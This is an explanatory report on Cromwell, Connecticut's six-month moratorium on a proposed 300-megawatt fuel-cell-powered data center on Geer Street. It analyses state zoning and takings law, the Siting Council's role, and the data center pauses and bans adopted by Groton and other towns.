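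Without a moratorium, the commission might have had to approve a data center it opposed. For a use allowed by right, section 8-3 of the General Statutes lets a commission deny or modify a site plan only if the plan fails to meet requirements already in the zoning or wetlands regulations, and the commission must give its reasons. If it misses the deadline for a decision, normally 65 days, the plan is legally presumed approved.

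The courts have read this strictly. In *TLC Development v. Planning and Zoning Commission* (1990), the Connecticut Supreme Court ruled for a developer whose site plan Branford's commission had refused largely because of traffic outside the property. The court explained that a town that lists a use as permitted in a district has conclusively decided that the use is suitable there. The commission cannot reopen that decision by considering the project's effect on traffic, town services, property values or the district's general harmony. Two years later, in *Friedman v. Planning and Zoning Commission*, the court allowed a limited look at outside traffic when a commission reviews a site's entrances and internal roads.

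On Geer Street, this would have made many of the residents' objections legally irrelevant. The commission could not have refused the plan because of evidence about house prices, and could have refused it because of noise only if the plan violated a noise standard in the regulations. It could still have enforced its limits on matters such as height, drainage and distance from property lines, but a developer who fails one of those tests can usually revise the plan and reapply.

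At the December 3 hearing, by contrast, the commissioners were considering a change to the rules and could weigh every objection that residents raised.

### Why the filing date matters

Section 8-2h protects developers from rule changes while an application is pending. If an application conforms to the zoning regulations when the developer files it, the commission cannot reject it for failing to meet a change that takes effect later. For Global Common, the result depends on when it files:

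| Date of filing | Rules that would apply |
|---|---|
| Before the moratorium took effect | The old rules |
| During the moratorium | The moratorium, so the commission could refuse the application |
| After the moratorium, but before any new rules take effect | The old rules |
| After new rules take effect | The new rules |

If the pause ended on June 4 and the commission adopted strict new rules that took effect on June 20, Global Common could file on June 7 and have the commission judge its plan under the old rules, even if the review lasted all summer. Having only a draft of the new rules ready in June would not help the town.

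The same rule gave the commission a reason to act before the new year. Global Common expected to submit its site plan in early 2027. If the application conformed to the rules, a moratorium adopted after that would not have applied to the project.

The company had at least ten days' notice to file, because the first legal notice for a December 3 hearing had to appear by November 23. But by September it had completed only a preliminary site plan, and a full application for a campus of this size needs detailed engineering. A rushed application might not have conformed to the zoning regulations, and section 8-2h would then not have protected it.

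Global Common could also try to file an application during the pause. Filing would not lock in the old rules, because the moratorium is part of the regulations and the application would conflict with it. But if staff put the application aside, the company could later argue that the commission had missed its deadline and so had approved the plan by default. The commission would be safer voting to deny the application and citing the moratorium.

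### What the town's letter is worth

Only Global Common has described the town's letter about by-right zoning, and the company did not publish it, name its author or give its date. The letter probably came from the planning office, whose staff enforce the zoning rules.

The company can use the letter as evidence of how the town read its rules at the time. That could reassure a buyer or lender, and would make it awkward for the town to argue later that the old rules had never allowed a data center.

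But it is not a permit, and it almost certainly gives the company no lasting right to build:

- As the company described it, the letter dealt with the type of use. It did not approve a layout, 300 megawatts of computers or a power plant.
- The commission decides on site plans, and a staff member's reading of the rules does not settle its vote. If the dispute went to court, a judge would interpret the regulations independently.
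- Section 8-2h protects applications, and a request for a letter is not an application to build.

The company might instead rely on municipal estoppel, a doctrine that occasionally stops a town from going back on what an official said. Connecticut courts use it cautiously. In *Zoning Commission v. Lescynski* (1982), the state Supreme Court limited it to cases in which an official with the proper authority had wrongly led someone to break the rules and enforcing those rules would be highly unfair.

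Global Common's case doesn't fit well. The letter may have been accurate when the town sent it. Nothing in the company's description suggests that the town promised to keep its zoning the same, and an experienced developer knows that zoning can change. The company has spent money on its option, plans and gas supply, but it had not started to build.

Groton's moratorium applied to the developer of a data center on Route 117 even though the developer had a signed host agreement, according to The Day's *Groton data center pause is the right move* (2022). A letter about existing zoning is a weaker commitment than that contract.

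### The legal authority for a pause

Section 8-2, the main source of towns' zoning powers, does not expressly authorize moratoriums, but the Connecticut Supreme Court upheld one in the leading case, *Arnold Bernhard & Co. v. Planning and Zoning Commission* (1984). Westport's commission had paused business development for about nine months while it worked on new regulations, and a company with plans for a site there challenged the pause. The court reasoned that the general power to regulate land use includes the power to halt development for a reasonable time while a commission revises its rules.

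The *Arnold Bernhard* decision strongly supports Cromwell's moratorium, which is shorter than Westport's and covers only data centers instead of business development in general. No Connecticut appellate court appears to have ruled on a data center moratorium, so *Arnold Bernhard* remains the best guide.

WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026), a law firm's overview of data center moratoriums, describes a growing range of other legal challenges that developers elsewhere can bring. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt construction of new data centers nationwide until Congress passes AI safeguards, and that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical one in June. Cromwell's measure is much easier to defend than these bills because it is temporary and comes from a body whose job is to regulate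 land use.

### The best case against the town

Global Common's best argument would probably start with the letter, which confirmed that Geer Street was one of the places where Cromwell had already decided to allow data centers. The company could argue that the town changed course only after residents protested against one project, and did so weeks before the developer was due to file. State law forbids a commission from refusing a site plan that meets its standards, and it protects a pending application from new rules. The company could argue that both protections would mean little if a town could stop accepting applications whenever it expected an unpopular project.

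The town responds that the legislature chose to protect applications, not plans to apply. A developer who wants certainty can file early. Public opposition to a project also doesn't make a rule change illegal. A commission acts as a small legislature when it amends its regulations, and residents are supposed to be able to influence its decision. Courts generally ask whether the change reasonably serves the purposes of zoning, such as health and safety.

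The town can also argue that its old rules weren't written for a 300-megawatt campus with more than 900 fuel cells. A code that permits data centers may have been meant for office-sized buildings connected to the grid. The possible noise at nearby homes is a good reason to study the matter before accepting applications.

The town has the stronger position, especially if its moratorium covers every large data center in Cromwell and the commission works on new rules during the pause. Its case would weaken if the record showed that the commission wanted only to outlast Global Common's option on the land, or if the commission had done no serious work on the rules by June.

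A procedural mistake might give the company a better chance in court. If the town published its notice late or failed to notify the regional council, a judge might throw out the moratorium without deciding whether it was reasonable. The commission could then correct the mistake and adopt the moratorium again, but if the company filed a site plan in the meantime, section 8-2h would protect that plan from the new moratorium.

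Any appeal would probably be due in the second half of December, because Connecticut generally allows 15 days after the town publishes notice of a zoning decision. Zoning appeals often take more than six months, and a court might dismiss this one as moot if the moratorium ended first. Global Common may well decide to spend the money on a full site plan instead.

### Would Cromwell owe the developer compensation?

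The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires governments to pay when they take private property. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the use of property severely enough. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a permanent rule is usually a taking if it removes all of a property's economic value.

Landowners near Lake Tahoe tried to apply the same reasoning to a temporary halt. A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on their land for 32 months while it prepared a plan. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this was not automatically a taking, because the land would regain its value when the halt ended. Courts should instead weigh the circumstances of each case under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), mainly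 the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

The loss on Geer Street would be small. If the company had planned to file between January and March, the moratorium would delay it by about two to five months. Meanwhile, the property can still produce income from other uses, apparently including the sand-and-gravel business. The zoning letter would help the company show that it reasonably expected to build, but that expectation is unlikely to outweigh such a short delay. Global Common held only an option as of September, so the landowner might be in a better position to sue.

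Repeated extensions would raise the legal risk. The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority suggested that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". One six-month extension would bring Cromwell's moratorium to a year, and a second extension would take it past that.

More recent Supreme Court decisions have made some property claims easier to bring. *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) lets owners go straight to federal court, and *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) applies stricter limits to some fees that governments charge for permits. Neither changed the test for a temporary halt.

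### The power plant is mostly the state's decision

Section 16-50x of the General Statutes gives the Connecticut Siting Council exclusive jurisdiction over the sites of power plants under its authority, so a local moratorium on data centers cannot stop the Council from considering such a plant.

In Colchester, for example, the developer ReNew asked the Connecticut Siting Council in July 2022 to approve a 4.99-megawatt fuel cell plant for one data center. The Council approved it on October 14, eleven weeks later. In June 2023 ReNew asked to add 18 megawatts for a second data center, and the Council approved that after five months (Connecticut Siting Council, 2023). In each case, the fuel cells would meet about 99% of the data center's normal demand.

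ReNew used a shortcut called a declaratory ruling. A large power plant usually needs a Certificate of Environmental Compatibility and Public Need, which involves a longer review and a public hearing. The Council ruled that the Colchester fuel cells did not need a certificate because they would meet state air and water standards and would not have a substantial adverse effect on the environment.

Global Common could probably ask for the same treatment. Under Section 16-50k, the Council must approve "any fuel cell" by declaratory ruling unless it finds a substantial adverse environmental effect. The same sentence sets a 65-megawatt limit for certain other small power projects, which does not seem to apply to fuel cells. Even if it did, the first phase on Geer Street would probably fit under it. The outcome for the full campus is harder to predict. It would be about 17 times the size of the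 Colchester addition, and the Council could find its environmental effect large enough to require a full certificate.

Cromwell could still comment on a proposal for Geer Street, and the town or a residents' group could ask to take part in the case and propose conditions. In the Colchester case, ReNew notified the town, neighboring Hebron and the owners of adjoining land, and the Council invited both towns to comment. Colchester wrote in support. ReNew was the only party on the official service list, so no neighbor or town had formally joined the case. The Council must consider comments from other state agencies, but it doesn't have to follow them or a town's advice.

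State law also gives local zoning and wetlands bodies 65 days after an application to the Council to issue orders to "regulate and restrict" the location of a proposed power plant. The Council can overturn such an order with six votes. This process was designed for full certificate applications and may not be available if the developer seeks a declaratory ruling.

Whether the town can control the second data center depends largely on where the Council draws the boundary of the power plant's "site". The Council told ReNew that its own authority ends at that boundary, but its staff described a three-acre site that held both the additional fuel cells and the second data center. A developer might use that description to argue that a data center inside the boundary is beyond the town's control. The argument looks weak, because the ruling approved only the fuel cells and their associated equipment,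 and a data center is a customer of the plant rather than part of it. Cromwell would still have good reason to ask the Council to draw the boundary tightly around the fuel cells.

This division of power is a problem for residents worried about noise, because the town can write noise rules for the data center and its cooling fans but probably cannot enforce its own zoning limits on the fuel cells. The state's noise limits would still apply. The town could also limit a data center's power or floor area, which would limit how many fuel cells it needed. Or it could negotiate a noise limit for the whole campus in a host municipality fee agreement.

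The Council's conditions for Colchester included several safety measures that Cromwell residents would want. ReNew had to give local emergency responders a response plan and training before the plant started. It could not use natural gas to clean pipes, the practice that caused the Kleen Energy explosion. Before any pipe cleaning, it had to hire a special inspector whom the local fire marshal and building inspector had approved in writing.

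The Council approved the Colchester project, but it was not built. ReNew had until November 14, 2026, to finish both sets of fuel cells. On November 15, Cleanview knew of no data center under construction anywhere in Connecticut, so both approvals have probably lapsed unless the Council extended them or ReNew finished the fuel cells by the deadline.

### What could move forward before June

The moratorium blocks the approval that Global Common needs most, but much of the other work could continue:

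| Step | Who decides | Possible during the pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Site plan for the data center | Planning and Zoning Commission | No |
| Building permit for the data center | Town building official | No, because it needs zoning approval |
| Wetlands permit, if the site needs one | Town wetlands agency | Probably |
| Approval of the fuel cells | Connecticut Siting Council | Yes |
| Air permits | State environmental department | Yes |
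| Host municipality fee agreement | Town government | Yes, if the town is willing to negotiate |
| Gas contracts and land purchase | Private companies and landowners | Yes |

The moratorium may not stop the wetlands permit, because a separate law governs it. A zoning moratorium does not normally bind a wetlands agency, and state law lets a developer apply for a wetlands permit before filing a site plan. Another statute protects a pending wetlands application from later changes in the wetlands rules, but it would not protect the project from new zoning rules.

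The Council's review could finish around the same time as the pause. The Council had 180 days to decide the reopened Colchester case. If the same limit applied to a petition that Global Common filed in mid-December, a ruling would be due in mid-June. The company could then come to the commission with its power plant already approved, which might make the project more attractive to a buyer and put some pressure on the town.

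That approach would be expensive and risky. ReNew's petition specified the manufacturer, the number of fuel cells and the equipment layout, while Global Common had not publicly named a manufacturer. Global Common would have to design a power plant without having found a customer or knowing whether the town would still allow the building beside it.

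## What have other Connecticut towns done with such pauses?

Groton is the only Connecticut town known to have completed a data center moratorium, and the permanent rules it adopted afterward would prohibit even the first phase of the Geer Street campus. In 2026, Trumbull and West Haven adopted pauses, East Lyme banned data centers, and New Haven and Morris drafted pauses that they may or may not have adopted. Cromwell's commission can borrow from all of these towns, but it has half as much time as Groton's had.

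### How Groton went from a pause to a permanent cap

Groton's Town Council signed a host municipality fee agreement in April 2021 with Gotspace Data Partners, which wanted to build off Route 117. CT Examiner reported that during the talks, the town's zoning official decided that data centers counted as telecommunications facilities, which Groton allowed with site plan approval. Similarly, in 2026 Global Common had a letter saying that Cromwell's existing zoning allowed a data center.

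NE Edge, led by former Gotspace partner Thomas Quinn, brought Groton a second proposal in early 2022. It listed about 168 acres south of Interstate 95, slightly more than the Geer Street site. The plan called for two buildings of 250,000 square feet each, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Residents objected to the noise in particular. Councilor Bruce Jones toured four data centers in New York and New Jersey and found that three of them each made a different type of noise.

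NE Edge raised its offer to $3.5 million a year, more than twice what Quinn had earlier expected the project to pay. The council still voted 5–1, with three abstentions, to end the talks in March 2022, according to The Day's *Groton Town Council votes to discontinue efforts to pursue agreement*.

That vote did not change the zoning. A lawyer for the landowner questioned whether the council could call the site unsuitable for a data center, since the zoning commission usually makes such judgments. Gotspace's agreement also remained in force, so the company could still have filed an application. In June the Planning and Zoning Commission adopted a one-year pause on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet, which took effect on July 15. The commission set a minimum size because a broad definition could have stopped the town from replacing "the servers down at town hall", as planning official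 Deborah Jones put it.

The town had already hired the Horsley Witten Group, an engineering and planning firm, for $7,000. The firm's contract required it to research subjects such as water use, fuel, electronic waste and fire suppression, then write a memo and draft rules, The Day reported. It initially advised keeping data centers in light industrial zones and regulating those of 10,000 square feet or more.

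The commission went much further. In June 2023 it unanimously adopted rules that The Day's *Groton approves region’s first data center regulations* describes in detail:

- A data center can be no larger than 12,500 square feet and can go only in an industrial zone.
- It cannot be within 1,500 feet of a property that has another data center.
- It cannot use fossil fuels for power, except after a sudden power loss.
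- It cannot use evaporative cooling.
- It must meet the state's noise standards and have a fire suppression plan.

A developer also needs a special permit and an agreement showing that the water and electric utilities can meet the demand, according to The Day's *Groton’s proposed data center regs to go to public hearing*. Tighter size limits apply to the small data centers that businesses run for their own use.

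The commission based the cap on a survey of what local companies used. One member, Susan Sutherland, said she believed the largest data center belonged to the drug company Pfizer and covered about 12,000 square feet. But the cap does not apply to Pfizer's data center, because it is in the City of Groton, which has its own zoning. Chris Regan, who had worked for NE Edge, told the commission that the rules would keep data centers out of town entirely. That was true of the kind NE Edge builds, since one of its proposed buildings was 20 times the size of the cap.

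A town that copied Groton's noise rule without the size cap would give neighbors little new protection, since data centers must meet the state's noise limits anyway. Bryan Sayles, who founded a group that opposed the Millstone project, argues that Connecticut towns depend on outdated sound codes they cannot enforce, and he wants the state to revise its standards (Sayles, 2026).

Groton's new rules were due to take effect on July 14, 2023, just as the pause ended, so developers had no gap in which to file under the old ones. Gotspace had never filed a zoning application, and its fee agreement with the town was due to lapse that same month. Its manager, Nicholas Fiorillo, accused the town of going back on the agreement and planned to appeal. The outcome of any appeal is unclear, but *Connecticut Moratoria* (2026), an inventory from April, still lists the cap as the result of Groton's pause.

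Before Groton's pause ended, NE Edge had turned to Millstone, less than 15 miles away, where it proposed a campus three times as large. A town's restrictions can therefore move a project to a neighboring town whose residents had no vote on the restrictions.

### What towns did in 2026

| Town | Date | Length | What it covers | What prompted it | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
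| Groton | June 2022 | One year | Data centers over 5,000 sq ft | Two developers' plans | Permanent cap of 12,500 sq ft |
| Morris | Draft, March 2026 | 12 months | Data centers and battery storage | No named project | Adoption unconfirmed |
| West Haven | By June 2026 | One year | New data centers | Worries about electric rates, environment and health | Apparently in force |
| New Haven | Proposed by July 2026 | 12 months | New data centers and conversions | No city rules on data centers | Committee approval in August; final vote unconfirmed |
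| Trumbull | September 2026 | Two years | New data centers | Probably plans for the former Nasdaq site | In force |
| East Lyme | October 2026 | Indefinite | All data center development | No proposal | In force |

Trumbull's pause is the longest of these, and it took effect immediately. Larkin reported that many residents at the hearing still thought it was not enough. One likely reason is the town's former Nasdaq data center, which Pennello said could become an AI data center despite the moratorium. A pause on new facilities does little about an existing data center, and Connecticut's zoning law generally protects existing uses when a town changes its rules. Global Common could not use the same exception on Geer Street, where it would have to build a new facility.

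East Lyme's Zoning Commission unanimously adopted a ban on data centers instead of a moratorium. The ban took effect on October 24. Anne Thurlow, who chairs the commission, wanted to keep data centers out until the town knew more about them and said the ban "could always be reversed if the town wanted to", Moritz and Lockhart reported. She was in effect describing a moratorium without an end date. Nobody had proposed a data center in East Lyme, but the town borders Waterford, where NE Edge had wanted to build, and Sayles's group drew members from both towns.

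In New Haven, Alderman Richard Furlow proposed a 12-month pause, during which a working group would have six months, the length of Cromwell's entire moratorium, to recommend zoning standards. A committee of the Board of Alders voted on August 4 to recommend the measure to the full board, with exemptions for quantum computing and life sciences research, according to Govly's *BoA Legislation Committee 8/4/2026* (2026), a short summary of the meeting. New Haven has Yale University and many biotechnology companies, so a pause without those exemptions might have stopped laboratories the city wants. It is unclear whether the full board has voted.

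West Haven adopted a one-year pause. Mayor Borer cited electric rates, the environment and health, according to *West Haven Community Pulse* (2026), an online news digest. Residents had already complained of an industrial hum.

Morris's draft is mainly useful as a model because it closes several loopholes. Mullen defined a data center as "a facility, structure, or campus of structures", so a developer could not avoid the pause by dividing a project among several buildings. The draft would stop expansions as well as new construction. It would also bar applications to change the zoning rules or map in a data center's favor, and it lists subdivisions, special permits and site plans so that no other local approval could go ahead. Small server rooms that serve another business on the same property would be exempt.

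The draft would also require the commission to use the 12 months to study fire safety, groundwater, noise, the electric grid and cooling water, then prepare and adopt new rules "as appropriate". A list like this could help a town defend its pause in court by showing what the time was for. The definition mentions substations, backup generators and batteries, but not a power plant that runs all the time, which matters for a project like Cromwell's.

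### What Cromwell could do when its pause ends

The commission has four main choices, and it could combine some of them.

**A ban** would stop both the 40-megawatt first phase and the full campus. The town board in Dryden, in upstate New York, paused data centers for 18 months, briefly extended the pause, and banned them permanently in February 2026, according to 607 News Now's *Dryden Town Board bans data centers* (2026). WAMC's *Holyoke City Council approves data center ban* (2026) reported that the council in Holyoke, Massachusetts, passed a ban in June by nine votes to four, exactly the margin it needed. A ban is quick to write because it requires no decision about how much noise or water use is acceptable. If Cromwell's commission ran short of time, it could adopt a ban by June and replace it later with detailed standards. Global Common could still ask the commission to change the rules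 again, as Charter Development did in Wallingford.

**A size cap** would probably have the same effect on this project unless the commission set it very high. The data center planned at Millstone would have used 200 to 300 megawatts in about 1.5 million square feet, according to The Day's *Waterford residents criticize lack of information about data center*. At that density, a 12,500-square-foot building would hold roughly 1.7 to 2.5 megawatts, so reaching 300 megawatts would take at least 120 such buildings. AI computers can be packed much more tightly, but even at five times the upper figure, one building would hold about 12.5 megawatts, less than a third of the first phase.

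A cap in megawatts would control a project's effects better than a cap in square feet, because computers keep getting denser. Mansfield, Massachusetts, uses power as one of its criteria. Cromwell would also need to decide whether a cap applies to each building or to the whole site. Groton's definition covers servers in "multiple contiguous locations", which would make it hard to present a campus as many small data centers.

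Groton's other rules would also be hard for Global Common to meet. Its fuel cells would run on natural gas every day, which Groton forbids. A developer might argue that a town cannot use such a rule to block a power plant that the Connecticut Siting Council has approved. The ban on evaporative cooling would be easier to meet, since the operator could use dry cooling, though it is noisier.

A special permit would leave the most room for negotiation. *Draft Data Centers Ordinance*, a local zoning proposal, would require one so that a planning board can review energy, water, noise and emissions at each site. The effect on a 300-megawatt data center depends on the numbers in the standards.

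Distance is a good example. If the Geer Street site were a square, each side would be about 2,600 feet:

| Distance required from every property line | Land left for building | What would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | About 61 acres | The full campus, which needs about 53 acres |
| 1,000 feet | About 9 acres | Only the first phase, at about 7 acres |

The real site has an irregular shape and three pipelines, so less would fit. A rule that measured from the nearest homes would leave the developer more room wherever the neighboring land was empty.

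A strict noise limit could be just as decisive. A draft that the Vermont Legislature (2026) considered in May would limit data centers to 42 dBA by day and 39 at night, compared with Connecticut's industrial limits of 61 and 51. By the rough estimate used earlier for Geer Street, the full set of fuel cells would need to be about 6,400 feet from a home to meet 39 dBA, and the first phase about 2,400 feet. Walls that cut the noise by 10 decibels would reduce the distance for the full set to about 2,000 feet. If Cromwell itself wrote such a limit, the limit would probably apply only to the cooling equipment, not the fuel cells.

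If the town changes nothing, the old rules would return in June. If those rules allow a data center by right, as Global Common claims, the fee agreement would be the town's main remaining influence over the first phase or the full campus.

A special permit with a megawatt limit would suit a town that might accept a small data center but not a 300-megawatt one. It is also the hardest option to write well. In its guidance *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, advises towns to pause for at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. Cromwell's six months barely meets that minimum.

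### Are towns acting too early?

In April 2026, *Connecticut Moratoria* listed no data center moratorium in force in the state. By early December, West Haven, Trumbull, East Lyme and Cromwell had all apparently adopted pauses or bans. Moritz and Lockhart reported in October that efforts to pause or ban data centers had outpaced proposals to build them. Cleanview counted five planned data centers in the state in November, which suggests that the numbers of restrictions and planned projects are not far apart. The mismatch is mostly geographic, because several towns writing restrictions have no known project.

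Those who think the towns are overreacting can point out that developers have built little in Connecticut, where electricity is so expensive. A town that bans data centers before anyone proposes one has no design to study, and it may turn away a small project with few drawbacks. Rachael Franco, the only Groton councilor to vote against ending talks with NE Edge, had serious concerns about noise, but she worried that the town was telling businesses "we don't want to talk to you, go away."

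The main argument for acting early is that state law shields pending applications from new rules. A town that waits for a proposal may wait too long, as Cromwell nearly did. Elizabeth Raisbeck of Groton Conservation Advocates made a related argument in 2022, saying that legislators had promised environmental protections when they passed the tax breaks but never delivered them, leaving towns on their own.

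High electricity prices are also less likely to deter data centers now that developers like Global Common plan to generate their own power, and other towns near large gas pipelines could attract similar projects. A short pause does a town little harm when nobody has applied to build, so the early moratoriums look prudent. An indefinite ban is harder to justify without a proposal, unless the town keeps studying the subject and sets a date to reconsider.

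### State policy and the national wave

Governor Ned Lamont said in early 2026 that Connecticut should "slow down" new data centers unless they come with additional electric generation, according to Hartford Business Journal. That condition applies to the projects and is not guidance for towns. Lee Hoffman, a lawyer at Pullman & Comley, interpreted the governor's position as a call for care, telling Hartford Business Journal (2026), "I think Connecticut doesn't want to have a moratorium on data centers." The legislature also left the matter unsettled when its attempt to repeal the tax breaks failed in May.

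Governor Lamont's condition could make local disputes more common because it favors projects that bring their own power, which put a power plant as well as a data center near people's homes. Global Common's plan appears to meet the condition, and hundreds of Cromwell residents protested against it. Hoffman said some provisions of state law also complicate private efforts to pair data centers with independent power sources, and he suggested New Hampshire's new category of "off-grid" electricity providers as a possible model.

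Cromwell joined a fast-growing national movement. No official count of local moratoriums exists, but at least four of the country's 20 largest cities adopted one in 2026: Seattle (WilmerHale); Indianapolis, through 2027 (Mirror Indy, 2026); San Diego, by unanimous vote (KPBS, *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers*, 2026); and San Jose (Menconi, *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*, 2026). Legislators in at least a dozen states also proposed statewide pauses that year. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause in June for data centers expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul froze state permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more (CNY Signal, *Auburn Council Votes Unanimously to Back New York Data Center Moratorium*). The full Geer Street campus would far exceed both thresholds.
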